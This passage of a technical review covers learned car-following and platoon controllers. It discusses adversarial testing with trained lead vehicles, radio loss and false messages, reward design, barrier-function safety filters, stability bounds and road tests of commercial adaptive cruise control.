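| 17 to 35 m/s | 315.2 (13%) | 1.2 |
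| 12 to 35 m/s | 644.0 (26%) | 2.0 |

The imitation-learned follower crashed in about a fifth of drives even at speeds it had trained on. It kept accelerating whenever its time headway was above 2 s, even if the lead vehicle was braking and much slower. In the demonstrations, a long headway probably almost always meant that accelerating was right, so the network learned to rely on headway even though relative speed was also an input. IDM does not have this flaw. For example, a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, 62.5 m behind a car travelling at 17 m/s, has a time headway of 2.5 s. In that situation, IDM with Jiang and colleagues' parameters brakes at about 2.9 m/s².

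The imitation-learned follower crashed more often when the lead vehicle was allowed to drive more slowly, and less often when it was allowed to drive faster. The reinforcement-learned follower crashed only when the higher speeds were allowed. The crash counts also depend on how quickly the lead vehicle's network learned. Against the imitation-learned follower, the network took about 245 drives to cause its first crash in the 12 to 30 m/s range, but about 1,031 in the 17 to 35 m/s range.

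Over all the tests, the imitation-learned follower crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 drives and the reinforcement-learned one 16 times. In the 10-hour test, the imitation-learned network had looked safer. Both networks averaged a time headway within 0.01 s of the target, but the smallest gap was 23.8 m for the imitation-learned network and 7.8 m for the reinforcement-learned one. Even the minimum gap reflects only the situations that occurred in the test.

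In each training run, the lead vehicle tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, which differed from run to run. A single run would therefore have exposed only some of the follower's weaknesses.

In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) later trained the imitation-learned follower further, against lead vehicles that kept learning at the same time. To preserve its normal driving, they added a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. They then tested each version against five newly trained lead vehicles at 12 to 30 m/s, and in ordinary driving.

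| Further training | Crashes per 2,500 drives, new lead vehicles | Crashes in ordinary driving | Average time headway in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| One fixed lead vehicle, no penalty for changed behaviour | 0 | 0 | 21.08 s |
| One fixed lead vehicle | 2,490 | 55 | 3.30 s |
| One learning lead vehicle | 1,150 | 0 | 2.02 s |
| 5 learning lead vehicles | 456 | 0 | 1.99 s |
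| 10 learning lead vehicles | 224 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 25 learning lead vehicles | 78 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| 50 learning lead vehicles | 320 | 0 | 1.99 s |

Training the follower against 25 lead vehicles cut crashes by 90% and hardly changed ordinary driving. Followers trained against a single lead vehicle learned to counter that one and, with the penalty in place, did worse than the original follower against new ones. Training against 50 lead vehicles gave worse results than training against 25, probably because the total amount of training was fixed, so the follower had less practice against each lead vehicle.

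The version without the penalty never crashed because it stayed 585 m behind on average. At that distance a lane carries about 170 vehicles an hour.

The best hardened version that still drove normally crashed in 3% of drives, while the reinforcement-learned follower had no crashes in the same speed range without any hardening. This compares only two networks, but in this case the original training method mattered more than the hardening.

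### Late, lost and false messages

According to *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), most researchers who apply multi-agent reinforcement learning to platoons assume a perfect radio link. *GNN-based Multi-Agent Control of Traffic Shockwaves in Sparse Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its learned traffic controller ran only with idealised communication. This kind of training does not reward a policy for checking messages against its own radar. If messages stop, the policy has to act on an old message or a blank input, and it was not trained to handle either. A policy that uses only sensors gets less warning of changes ahead, but a radio failure does not change its inputs.

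A follower that relies on radio messages can do worse than one that has none. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds. A follower with only radar and a drivetrain that takes 0.3 s to respond loses 2.7 m of its gap. A follower that waits for radio messages, sent ten times a second, can respond 1 s late and lose 9 m if nine in a row go missing just as the braking starts. If the last message before the outage reported that the car ahead was accelerating, a follower that keeps using it may speed up while the other car brakes.

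Xu and colleagues trained and tested their policy with delays and losses. Five automated followers drove behind a leader whose speed came from recorded traffic on a California freeway. Each follower's inputs included its own last command and the age of the latest message. A separate network selected which vehicles' messages to use and gave more weight to closer vehicles.

Each vehicle's score is a weighted average of its squared headway and relative-speed deviations, so lower is better. Because the deviations are squared, the square root of the ratio between two scores gives the factor by which the deviations grew.

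| Method | First follower | Fifth follower | Growth of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWOC (classical, adjusts for delay and loss) | 0.109 | 0.312 | 69% |
| DEC-MARL (learned, adjusts for delay only) | 0.114 | 0.279 | 56% |
| D³PG (learned, adapts whom it listens to) | 0.097 | 0.221 | 51% |
| LEB-MARL (learned, ignores radio quality) | 0.103 | 0.221 | 46% |
| DCT-MARL (Xu and colleagues' own) | 0.086 | 0.103 | 9% |

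Growth of 9% over four vehicles is much better than the other results, but it is still about 2% per vehicle, and deviations that kept growing at that rate would double after about 30 more vehicles. The classical method performed worst at the tail, so learning is not the main cause of the problems with poor radio links. However, Xu and colleagues did not report crashes or test a controller that uses only sensors, so their results do not show whether using a poor radio link was better than ignoring it.

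Messages between vehicles do not always help, even when the link works perfectly. In Hua and colleagues' tests, which did not simulate lost messages, CommNet and DIAL had the two worst rewards. Both methods learn what to send.

It may also be possible to repair a policy without retraining it. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an added module that predicts missing messages from earlier ones and estimates how reliable each prediction is. In a simulated combat game, teams with the module kept 92.1% of their normal win rate when 90% of messages were lost. If losses at that rate are random, an interruption lasts ten steps on average. In a platoon that exchanges messages ten times a second, that is 1 s, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 m. A car following at 5 m has much less room for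 wrong predictions than a team playing a game.

False messages are worse than lost ones because they mislead the receiver instead of just leaving it uninformed. According to Hu and colleagues, a false message can also distort how the receiver interprets later ones, so their module checks each message against its own predictions and other senders' reports.

For a simple classical control law, an engineer can calculate in advance how a false acceleration message will change the gap. Suppose the follower adds half of the reported acceleration to its command (k_a = 0.5) and corrects its gap with k_p = 0.2. If the car ahead drives at a steady speed but its messages keep reporting an acceleration of 2 m/s², the follower closes in until the gap correction cancels the extra 1 m/s², which leaves it 5 m too close. For a neural network, engineers usually have to find such effects by testing.

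Ordinary tests can miss vulnerability to false data in classical controllers as well as learned ones. *Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2024) shows that one cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) law can be written in several ways that use different combinations of sensors. All the versions drive identically when the data are true, but some are much more robust when an attacker falsifies them. For example, a car can measure relative speed by radar or calculate it from the speed that the car ahead transmits, and the two values differ only when the transmitted speed is false.

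False sensor readings can cause errors in any controller. If the measured gap is 5 m too long, IDM settles 5 m too close. *TRACER* describes a check for this kind of attack that calculates how strongly IDM would react to small changes in gap, speed and relative speed, and starts a recovery if any of these sensitivities leaves the range seen in normal driving. But an error that grows slowly could probably go undetected, because once the car has settled at the wrong distance, its readings look the same as in normal driving.

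Classical CACC also fails when messages are lost or delayed. The controller in *A Controller for Network-Assisted CACC based Platooning* (Partani, Weinand and Schotten, 2019) kept its platoon stable until a certain number of consecutive messages were lost, and then vehicles collided. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) models a follower that keeps using the last acceleration it received and can collide if the car ahead starts braking during a long outage. In *Research on the Influence of Communication Delay and Packet Loss*, spacing errors under a classical controller rose from 0.1 m to 0.78 m as the delay rose from 0 to 8 ms. A car at 30 m/s travels only 24 cm in 8 ms, so the controller must have amplified the effect of the delay.

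*Impact of Information Flow Topology on Safety* (2022) simulated ten vehicles under a classical controller, with up to 60% of messages lost, and found that followers did less emergency braking, especially near the tail, when they received messages from several vehicles ahead. If half of all messages are lost independently, the chance that a follower receives nothing falls from 50% with one sender to 0.2% with nine. A longer time gap also helps but reduces road capacity, according to *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021).

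Another remedy is to detect the failure and switch to ordinary ACC, as some systems described in *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) do. But ACC needs a longer time gap than CACC, for example 1 s instead of 0.67 s with a drivetrain lag of 0.5 s. At 25 m/s, a follower at the minimum CACC gap must fall back about 8 m, and it is too close until it does.

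### Rewards that leave out safety

Under a typical reward, a policy can improve its score by accepting a small risk of crashing. The 2020 benchmark penalizes each vehicle 1,000 points for a crash, so a policy that crashes in one run out of 1,000 loses about 1 point per run on average. The penalty for a constant headway error of 5 cm is 0.0025 points per step, or 1.5 points over the 600 steps of a run. Ignoring discounting, training would favor the riskier policy if it removed that error. In Hua and colleagues' version, a crash also ends the training episode, so the vehicles receive no further penalties for headway errors.

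Such a policy would also get little feedback about its crashes, because it would crash about twice in the 2020 benchmark's million training steps, or about 1,700 full runs. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding collisions should come first, but they did not focus on safe learning, and their controllers crashed repeatedly in Slow-down.

Penalizing short times to collision gives the network feedback before a crash, and much more often than crashes do. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, most of the learned methods crashed more often without this penalty. With it, the best method, PPO, joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and crashed in under 1%, regardless of traffic. Two other methods succeeded in fewer than 90% of attempts in heavy traffic. The penalty made these two fail to join more often, so it replaced some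 crashes with failed attempts.

The form of the safety term also matters. Jiang and colleagues use a reward that adds terms for gap, safety and comfort, and note that most rewards for learned ACC are similar. Their safety term is log(TTC/4) when the time to collision is below 4 s, and zero otherwise. A car following at 1 m therefore gets no penalty from this term if both cars drive at the same speed. It gets almost no reward from the gap term, but the same is true of a car following several hundred metres behind. The total reward is therefore similar for a dangerously short gap and a wastefully long one, unless the cars are closing. The safety penalty also grows slowly as the time to collision falls. With the natural logarithm, the term is −1.0 at 1.5 s and only −2.1 at 0.5 s. This may be one reason why MADDPG did better than IDM on their averages but spent more time at short times to collision.

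Reward terms for energy and comfort can also compete with safety. In Hua and colleagues' reward, the weight on motor power is 10. If the power is in kilowatts, as in their results, saving 1 kW raises the reward as much as removing a headway error of 3.2 m, even if the gap is too short. Their vehicles still did not crash in testing.

A reward can also put too much weight on safety, as with the follower that stayed 585 m behind. Classical controllers have a similar problem because engineers choose their gains. A PD controller tuned for the lowest average headway error can hold its gap well in the tuning scenario but leave little margin in an emergency.

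### What a test set has to contain

A test set needs scenarios harder than gentle speed changes by the lead vehicle. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) lists cut-ins, emergency braking and several vehicles with learned controllers in a row, with light and heavy vehicles in front and behind. The vehicle behind matters because a follower that brakes hard enough to avoid the car ahead may be hit from the rear. According to the paper, an existing driver-assistance algorithm could not handle these cases either.

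A vehicle joining the platoon is another useful test. In *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, a vehicle joins in front of four others at half their speed and immediately brakes to a standstill. The first of the four therefore starts 5.4 m too close to it. The paper's mathematically designed controller kept the whole platoon safe, even with radio delays of 0.1 to 0.2 s.

The conditions also need to be tested in combination. *Task-Oriented Semantic Communication for Hazard Warning and Remote Operation* (2026) simulates 7,290 runs of emergency braking with two classical CACC laws. It varies platoon size, the distance between platoons and other factors, and adds vehicles that compete for the radio channel. It then uses a decision tree to find which combinations lead to collisions. Platoon size should be included in such tests because it also affects radio communication. In *Experimentally-Driven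 Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), messages were lost more often and arrived later once the platoon had more than three vehicles.

Ordinary runs are a slow way to find rare failures. Ten hours of driving is 120 five-minute runs, and no crashes in 120 runs is compatible with a crash rate of about 2.5%. The follower trained with reinforcement learning crashed in 0.03% of its drives behind hostile lead vehicles. At that rate, a test would need about 9,400 runs, or nearly 800 hours, to have a 95% chance of showing at least one crash. Training a lead vehicle to cause failures finds them faster, but finding different kinds of failure takes several training runs.

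Researchers have to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for an automated truck in simulated cut-ins. Of 300 runs, nine ended in a collision and ten more were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 s. The paper counts a crash as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. Four of the nine crashes met this definition, and the other five were failures of the truck's planner. The time to collision fell below its threshold 2.24 s before impact on average, but the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 s before impact, too late to serve as a warning.

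Every run should include a tuned classical controller, such as IDM, and, if the policy uses radio, a controller that uses only sensors. If IDM crashes in the same run, the cause is more likely to be the gap, the brakes or the road than the policy's training.

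## Stability bounds and safety filters for learned controllers

Because tests can miss rare failures, some researchers limit in advance what the learned part of a controller can do. They bound the size of its corrections, override its commands when a gap gets too short, penalise growing disturbances during training, or let it choose only the gears. Bounds and overrides can come with proofs, but each proof holds only for certain vehicles and manoeuvres.

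### A small correction with a bounded gain

Delgado and colleagues keep a classical controller as the main controller and add a neural network's output to its command. The classical controller keeps a constant time gap and uses data from the vehicle ahead. A disturbance observer compares the vehicle's measured acceleration with a model's prediction and compensates for the difference, which might come from a slope or a wrong estimate of the vehicle's mass. The network corrects the error that remains after this compensation.

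The network is a recurrent equilibrium network, which has memory and a gain that the designer can limit. The gain is the largest ratio of the output's L2 norm to the input's. With a gain of 0.25, the output's norm never exceeds a quarter of the input's, even for inputs that did not occur in training.

The limit matters because the network's correction changes the vehicle's motion, which then feeds back into the network. Let x be the vehicle's errors, μ the network's correction and δ the disturbance that the observer misses. The classical loop has a gain γ_d and the network a gain γ_m, so

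‖x‖ ≤ γ_d·(‖μ‖ + ‖δ‖)

‖μ‖ ≤ γ_m·(‖x‖ + ‖δ‖)

Substituting the second line into the first and collecting the x terms gives

‖x‖ ≤ γ_d·(1 + γ_m) / (1 − γ_d·γ_m) · ‖δ‖

The last step is valid only if γ_d·γ_m is below 1 (the small-gain condition). If this condition holds, the errors stay bounded whatever the network has learned.

The published control gains give a γ_d of about 2, so the network's gain has to stay below about 0.5. The errors can be up to 5 times the disturbance with a network gain of 0.25 and up to 14 times with a gain of 0.4, compared with 2 times without the network. The theorem therefore limits how much a network can increase the errors, but it cannot show that a network reduces them.

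Delgado and colleagues train the network offline on stored runs. They then replace its weights with the closest set that satisfies a matrix inequality enforcing the gain limit.

Extending the result to a whole platoon is harder, because every vehicle adds its own disturbance and the slowest waves travel down the string almost undiminished. However, a disturbance at one vehicle contributes little to the slowest waves, and faster waves shrink at every vehicle, so the effect k vehicles further back falls at least as fast as 1/k^1.5. The sum of 1/k^1.5 over infinitely many vehicles is about 2.6, so the total effect is bounded regardless of the platoon's length. A decay of only 1/k would not be enough, because that sum grows without limit. The platoon result needs a stricter limit on the network's gain than the small-gain condition, and it bounds the energy of the disturbance, not the smallest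 gap.

Like other string-stability guarantees, both results hold only while the vehicle can carry out every command, so they do not cover braking at the vehicle's limit.

The experiment used three 4 kg vehicles, a leader and two followers, with a time gap of 1 s. They exchanged data over Wi-Fi and computed a new command 50 times a second. The neural network had one memory state and two nonlinear units.

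| Measure | Classical controller | With the network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing RMSE, follower 1 | 0.217 m | 0.128 m | 40.9% |
| Spacing RMSE, follower 2 | 0.136 m | 0.119 m | 12.2% |
| Velocity RMSE, follower 1 | 0.063 m/s | 0.043 m/s | 32.6% |
| Velocity RMSE, follower 2 | 0.056 m/s | 0.040 m/s | 29.6% |

The network reduced all four errors, but the spacing error shrank less from the first follower to the second. The second follower's spacing error was 63% of the first's under the classical controller and 93% with the network. Two followers give only one such ratio, which is not enough to predict the error at the tenth vehicle.

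### A filter that can override the policy

A safety filter acts on the gap directly. It changes the policy's command only when the command would break a safety condition. That condition often uses a control barrier function, which is positive when the vehicle is safe and which the vehicle can always keep from falling too fast.

Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, apply this to car following. For a minimum time headway T_min and a minimum distance D_min, the safety margin is

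S = (D − D_min)/T_min − v

where D is the gap. S is the highest speed allowed at that gap minus the actual speed. The filter requires

rate of change of S ≥ −c·S

The smaller a vehicle's margin, the more slowly the vehicle may use it up, and a vehicle with no margin may not reduce it at all. If the condition always holds, the margin S decays no faster than e^(−c·t), so it never becomes negative.

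The gap changes at the rate v_ahead − v and the speed at the rate u, the commanded acceleration. The condition therefore becomes

u ≤ (v_ahead − v)/T_min + c·S

The filter applies whichever is lower, the policy's command or this limit.

This example uses the paper's values of T_min = 1.67 s and D_min = 1 m, and sets c = 1 per second. A car travelling at 25 m/s approaches one travelling at a steady 17 m/s, and the faster car's policy wrongly commands zero acceleration throughout. The time in the table starts when the limit reaches zero.

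| Time | Gap | Speed | Policy's command | Filter's limit | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 s | 58.7 m | 25.0 m/s | 0 | +4.8 m/s² | 0 |
| 0 s | 50.7 m | 25.0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 s | 41.5 m | 22.9 m/s | 0 | −2.2 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² |
| 3 s | 34.2 m | 19.7 m/s | 0 | −1.4 m/s² | −1.4 m/s² |
| 6 s | 30.2 m | 17.5 m/s | 0 | −0.3 m/s² | −0.3 m/s² |

Without the safety filter, the car would hit the one ahead at 6.3 s. With the filter, the car brakes at no more than 2.2 m/s² and settles about 29 m behind.

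This limit uses only the gap and the two speeds, which radar can measure. A filter that enforces a minimum time to collision also needs the acceleration of the car ahead. Molnar and colleagues note that range sensors rarely provide this, so it usually has to come by radio, and the filter then depends on accurate, timely messages.

The proof also requires that the car can brake hard enough. When the margin is zero, the car has to decelerate at its closing speed divided by T_min. A car limited to 2.5 m/s² can do this only at closing speeds up to 4.2 m/s, and a vehicle cutting in can easily create a higher one. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes an alternative margin based on stopping distance, which includes the follower's braking limit.

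### Safe reinforcement learning in a mixed platoon

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a barrier filter to a policy for cars approaching traffic lights. They simulated ten vehicles, some automated and the rest driven by IDM, on a road with four signals. The policy proposes an acceleration, and the filter finds the closest one that keeps a safe gap and does not run a red light. The reward falls with the squared difference between the proposed and filtered accelerations, so during training the policy learns to propose accelerations that require less correction.

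In the disturbed tests, the vehicle ahead of an automated car suddenly braked at 4 m/s², and the automated cars used a red-light start time that was 2 s too late. The policies had not been trained on either disturbance. The results below are for platoons with 40% automated cars, except the first row, which has none. Each collision count is a total over five runs, and the smallest gap and time to collision are each run's minimum, averaged across runs.

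| Controller | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, disturbed | Smallest gap, disturbed | Smallest time to collision, disturbed | Energy saved, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM drivers only | 0 | 19 | 1.0 m | 0.1 s | – |
| PID with barrier filter | 0 | 0 | 5.7 m | 1.7 s | −0.6% |
| Learned, safety only in the reward | 5 | 17 | 0 m | 0 s | 13.4% |
| Learned, limits on current speed only | 0 | 12 | 0 m | 0 s | 12.5% |
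| Learned, with barrier filter | 0 | 0 | 9.4 m | 3.5 s | 24.1% |

The filter explains why there were no collisions, since the PID controller with a filter also had none. The energy saving came from learning. The policy with limits on its current speed looked safe in ordinary runs but crashed 12 times in disturbed ones.

The proof does not fully cover the disturbed runs. The safety margin reserves the distance a car needs to lose its closing speed at full braking, which changes when the car ahead brakes. The published condition omits the acceleration of the car ahead, in effect assuming that it holds its speed. If the follower is closing at 5 m/s while the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the condition permits braking about 1.6 m/s² weaker than the proof requires. The simulated cars also carry out commands without delay.

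The lack of collisions is therefore an experimental result. There were none in 20 disturbed runs across all four shares of automated cars, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to 14% per run. In the same runs, the policy that had safety only in its reward had 61 collisions, so the filter clearly helps.

### Penalising amplification during training

Wang and colleagues penalise amplification while training their network, which predicts how a platoon will move. For each pair of vehicles with amplification ratio A, they add

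max(0, A − 1 − δ)²

to the quantity that training minimises, where δ is a small tolerance. A ratio of 1.25 with a tolerance of 0.05 costs 0.04. A similar term penalises growth at each frequency.

A squared penalty of this kind trades off against prediction accuracy. Suppose the prediction error falls by 0.01 for each unit increase in A, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The total loss is then lowest when A is 0.01 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.05 above the tolerated ratio. Because the penalty's slope is zero at the tolerated ratio, training will generally settle slightly above it if a higher A reduces the error.

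The penalty also covers only the examples in the training data, whereas the weight limits on Delgado and colleagues' network hold for every input.

Wang and colleagues trained separate models for different platoon lengths and counted the predictions in which disturbances grew beyond the tolerance.

| Vehicles | Predictions with growing disturbances | Largest amplification, first to last vehicle |
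|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.65% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.96% | 1.03 |
| 7 | 24.73% | 1.22 |

The last column covers only cases in which the real leader's speed varied noticeably. The average velocity error barely changed with platoon length, so an accuracy score would not have shown the jump at seven vehicles.

Removing the frequency penalty from the five-vehicle model cut the velocity error from 0.347 to 0.303 m/s but raised the largest growth at any single frequency from 2.2 to 10.2 times. Some waves more than doubled even with the penalty. Removing the penalty on pairs of vehicles further apart reduced growing disturbances to 0.11% of predictions, so adding a stability term does not reliably increase stability.

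Wang and colleagues' model is a predictor, and they leave tests inside a working controller to future work. The penalty can also make its predictions less realistic. Disturbances grew in 94% of the recorded human-driven platoons with a noticeable disturbance at the front, but in none of the model's predictions for the same cases. A controller that used these predictions to anticipate the human drivers behind it would underestimate how hard they brake.

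### Learning the gears and calculating the rest

In model predictive control (MPC), a vehicle predicts its motion over the next several steps, finds the commands that minimise an objective function within its physical limits, applies the first command and repeats the process. This works well for engine torque and braking force, which vary smoothly. Gears are harder to optimise because they are discrete. With three choices per step (up, down or stay) and 15 steps, there are more than 14 million possible sequences.

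In *Reinforcement Learning with Distributed MPC for Fuel-Efficient Platoon Control*, Mallick, Battocletti and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to choose the gear sequence and MPC to set torque and braking. At every step, each vehicle solves four optimization problems in parallel. One uses the network's gear sequence, and the other three each hold a constant gear, which is the lowest, middle or highest that suits the current speed. The vehicle applies the solution with the lowest objective value.

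A constant gear provably always leaves a solvable problem if the engine and brakes can hold any speed allowed in that gear. If the network proposes an impossible gear sequence, the vehicle uses a constant gear instead and loses only some efficiency. This guarantee assumes that the prediction model matches the vehicle, and extending it to an imperfect model is left for future work.

The researchers trained the network on one vehicle and copied it into a platoon of five. The cost function combined fuel use with tracking error. The baseline was an optimiser that searched gears and forces together, using up to 600 s of computing per vehicle for each 1 s step. On average, the learned controller's cost was 2.8% higher than the baseline's, compared with 5.5% for the constant gears alone and 16.9% for a controller that chose speed and gear separately. The learned controller was also one to two orders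 of magnitude faster than methods that search the gears directly.

Vehicles can still collide under this division of labour. They aim for a constant distance of 25 m and should stay at least 10 m apart, but the 10 m minimum is a soft constraint with a large penalty in the MPC, because a hard constraint could leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Mallick and colleagues note that the safe distance is not theoretically guaranteed and suggest an emergency backup controller. Their comparison covers cost and computing time, so it does not show whether disturbances grew along the five vehicles.

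### What the guarantees cost

The example filter would interfere with a platoon that drives perfectly by the 2020 benchmark's standard. With T_min = 1.67 s, the filter requires a 26 m gap at 15 m/s, but the benchmark's target is 20 m. A perfect policy would therefore have a constant headway error of 6 m at that speed. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) describes the general problem that a filter can create equilibria the original controller did not have.

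Lowering T_min to 0.8 s would solve this, because the required gap would fall to 13 m. But a car that can brake at 2.5 m/s² could then maintain the margin only up to a closing speed of 2 m/s. The engineer has to choose between a filter that requires longer gaps and one that covers fewer emergencies. The non-learned controller by Trakas and colleagues is an extreme case of this trade-off, because its proof requires a time gap of more than 12 s.

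A filter that only forbids short gaps also does not prevent long ones. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter can enforce its constraint while other parts of the system's state grow without limit.

The guarantees also depend on a model of the vehicle. The filter formula assumes the car carries out a command at once. If the car responds 0.3 s late while closing at 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by another 2.4 m, which the engineer has to add to the minimum distance. Learning does not remove this dependence. In *Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alves Neto and Mozelli, 2022), the network outputs a change in the acceleration command, and the controller sums these changes over time to correct lasting errors from slopes or a wrong mass. The controller still needs rough values for the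 vehicle's parameters to cancel drag and friction.

### Safe vehicles, sharper braking

A filter can keep every vehicle safe and still pass a harsher disturbance to the vehicles behind. One cause is that the filter does not act while the safety margin is large. In Molnar and colleagues' example, the unsafe controller gains also violate the condition for string stability. That controller has a margin of 2.4 m/s at its normal following distance, so the filter is not triggered as small waves grow from vehicle to vehicle.

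The filter can act late. Suppose a car slows from 20 m/s to 15 m/s at 1 m/s², and the policy of the car 60 m behind fails to respond. With c = 1 per second, the filter brakes the following car at up to 1.4 m/s², harder than the car ahead braked. With c = 5 per second, it intervenes even later and brakes at up to 2.2 m/s². A large c therefore gives the policy more freedom but makes the vehicles behind brake harder.

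Drivetrain lag can also cause a safety filter to amplify disturbances. While the time-headway filter is in control, it behaves like the simple follower law. Without lag, it only smooths the speed of the car ahead, but with lag, it can amplify disturbances if T_min is less than twice the lag. For a lag of 0.5 s, T_min = 0.8 s and c = 1, the worst wave grows by 16% per vehicle, reaching 2.8 times its original size after seven followers. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames note in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) that the usual proofs for these filters establish how robust safety is, but not how much stability the system loses when the filter intervenes.

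Lawan and Carrasco (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, explain that switching a safety filter on and off can make a system unstable even if it would be stable with the filter always on and with it always off. Engineers therefore cannot establish stability by testing the two modes separately.

Choosing gentler gains to avoid needing a filter may not be possible either. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (2024) analyses two automated cars with four human-driven ones between them. The rear automated car has to respond to the front one to achieve string stability. But with the paper's settings, the safety proof allows a gain of only about 0.06 per second on that response, and none of the provably safe gains are string-stable. The safety condition is sufficient but not necessary, so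 some string-stable gains may still be safe in practice.

One remedy is to design the controller so that its safety filter rarely has to act. Lawan and Carrasco derive a controller for linear systems that is both safe and stable while keeping the filter inactive. Learned policies can be trained toward the same aim. Yang and colleagues included the accelerations and energy use of the following vehicles in the reward, and compared the resulting policy with an otherwise similar one whose reward covered only its own car. Both had a barrier filter and neither crashed. In the disturbed runs with 40% automated cars, the policy rewarded for its followers' driving had a smallest gap of 9.4 m, compared with 8.3 m for the other policy, and a smallest time to collision of 3.5 s, compared with 3.0 s.

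## Tests with real vehicles

The cheapest road test of a platoon uses cars already on sale. Several cars drive in one lane with ACC on, the leader slows down a little, and GPS receivers record how each follower responds.

### Production ACC

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 vehicle models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They first ran each vehicle alone behind a lead car that changed speed in steps between 15.6 and 33.5 m/s. They then fitted the simple follower law to these records, using a gain k_p on the gap, a gain k_v on relative speed, and a sensing delay. All seven vehicles were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

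The condition for string stability without delay is k_p·h² + 2·k_v·h ≥ 2. The table applies it to four of the fourteen fits, including the highest and lowest results, to show how far they were from meeting it.

| Model and gap setting | Time gap h | k_p | k_v | k_p·h² + 2·k_v·h (must be at least 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shortest | 0.82 s | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.59 |
| A, longest | 2.05 s | 0.012 | 0.167 | 0.74 |
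| D, longest | 1.85 s | 0.022 | 0.221 | 0.89 |
| G, shortest | 0.55 s | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.30 |

A longer gap alone does not fix this, because the cars respond too gently to relative speed. At its longest gap setting, model A would need a relative-speed gain k_v of about 0.47, nearly three times the fitted value. The sensing delay, estimated from the fits at 0.15 to 0.99 s, raises the required k_v further. Stronger responses make the ride less comfortable, which may be why manufacturers avoid them.

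The researchers then drove seven model A cars in a row behind a leader at 22.4 m/s (50 mph). The seven cars used the shortest gap setting, which is about 26 m at that speed. The leader slowed by 2.7 m/s. Each car braked more than the one ahead, and the last slowed by more than 11.2 m/s, to below 25 mph. The ACC on this model does not work below that speed, so it switched off and the driver had to take over.

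The speed drop grew about fourfold over seven cars, an average of 23% per car. At that rate, the first follower would have slowed by 3.3 m/s when the lead car slowed by 2.7 m/s, a difference a driver would hardly notice. The system could easily have seemed stable in a test with only one follower.

The fitted model matched model A's speed in the two-car tests with typical errors of 0.1 to 0.4 m/s, but it underestimated how much the slowdown grew along the platoon. In a simulation of the same eight-car test, the last car slowed only to just under 15 m/s, which means the speed drop grew by about 16% per car.

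How much disturbances grew also differed between car models. Gunter and colleagues simulated platoons of up to 15 cars and stopped a run when a gap reached zero or a car fell below its ACC's minimum speed. Model F at its shortest following setting failed in platoons of more than four cars, while model C, a hybrid, completed the run with all 15. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking, so a gap of zero does not mean real cars would have collided.

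Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found the same instability in a 2015 luxury electric car, but also found that a moderately long string of such cars can still damp some disturbances (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*).

Only model A drove in a real platoon, and the cars are from 2015 and 2018, so newer software could behave differently. The eight-car test also did not compare ACC with human drivers, who amplify disturbances too, possibly more than ACC does.

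### What radio changed on the road

Radio-linked platoons predate tests of production ACC. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a US research consortium demonstrated high-speed platooning with radio links on Interstate 15 in San Diego in 1997. The obstacles included achieving reliable communication and accurate positioning, and the programme ended in the late 1990s when research budgets tightened.

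Later experiments showed that CACC can prevent the growth in disturbances that ACC allows. Gunter and colleagues based their set-up partly on tests by Milanés and Shladover, who showed how to design a string-stable connected system. They also cite experiments in which connected cars achieved string stability with human drivers in the string. In 2019, no car on sale had the communication link that CACC needs.

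The seven production systems had fitted time gaps of 0.54 to 1.13 s at their shortest settings, plus a standstill distance of 5 to 15 m. CACC tests on signalled city roads have used 0.6 s, and the shortest time gaps held with radio communication are about 0.3 s.

Massow and colleagues kept the spacing error below 20 cm in road tests at a constant distance of under 3 m. An earlier passenger-car demonstration used gaps of about 6 m and a leader that broadcast to every car.

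The growth of 3 to 16% per car in Massow and colleagues' tests is lower than the 23% in the eight-car ACC test, but the figures are hard to compare because the first is for acceleration at low speed over one follower and the second is for speed at 22 m/s over seven. Isolating the effect of radio requires running the same cars through the same manoeuvre with the link on and off.

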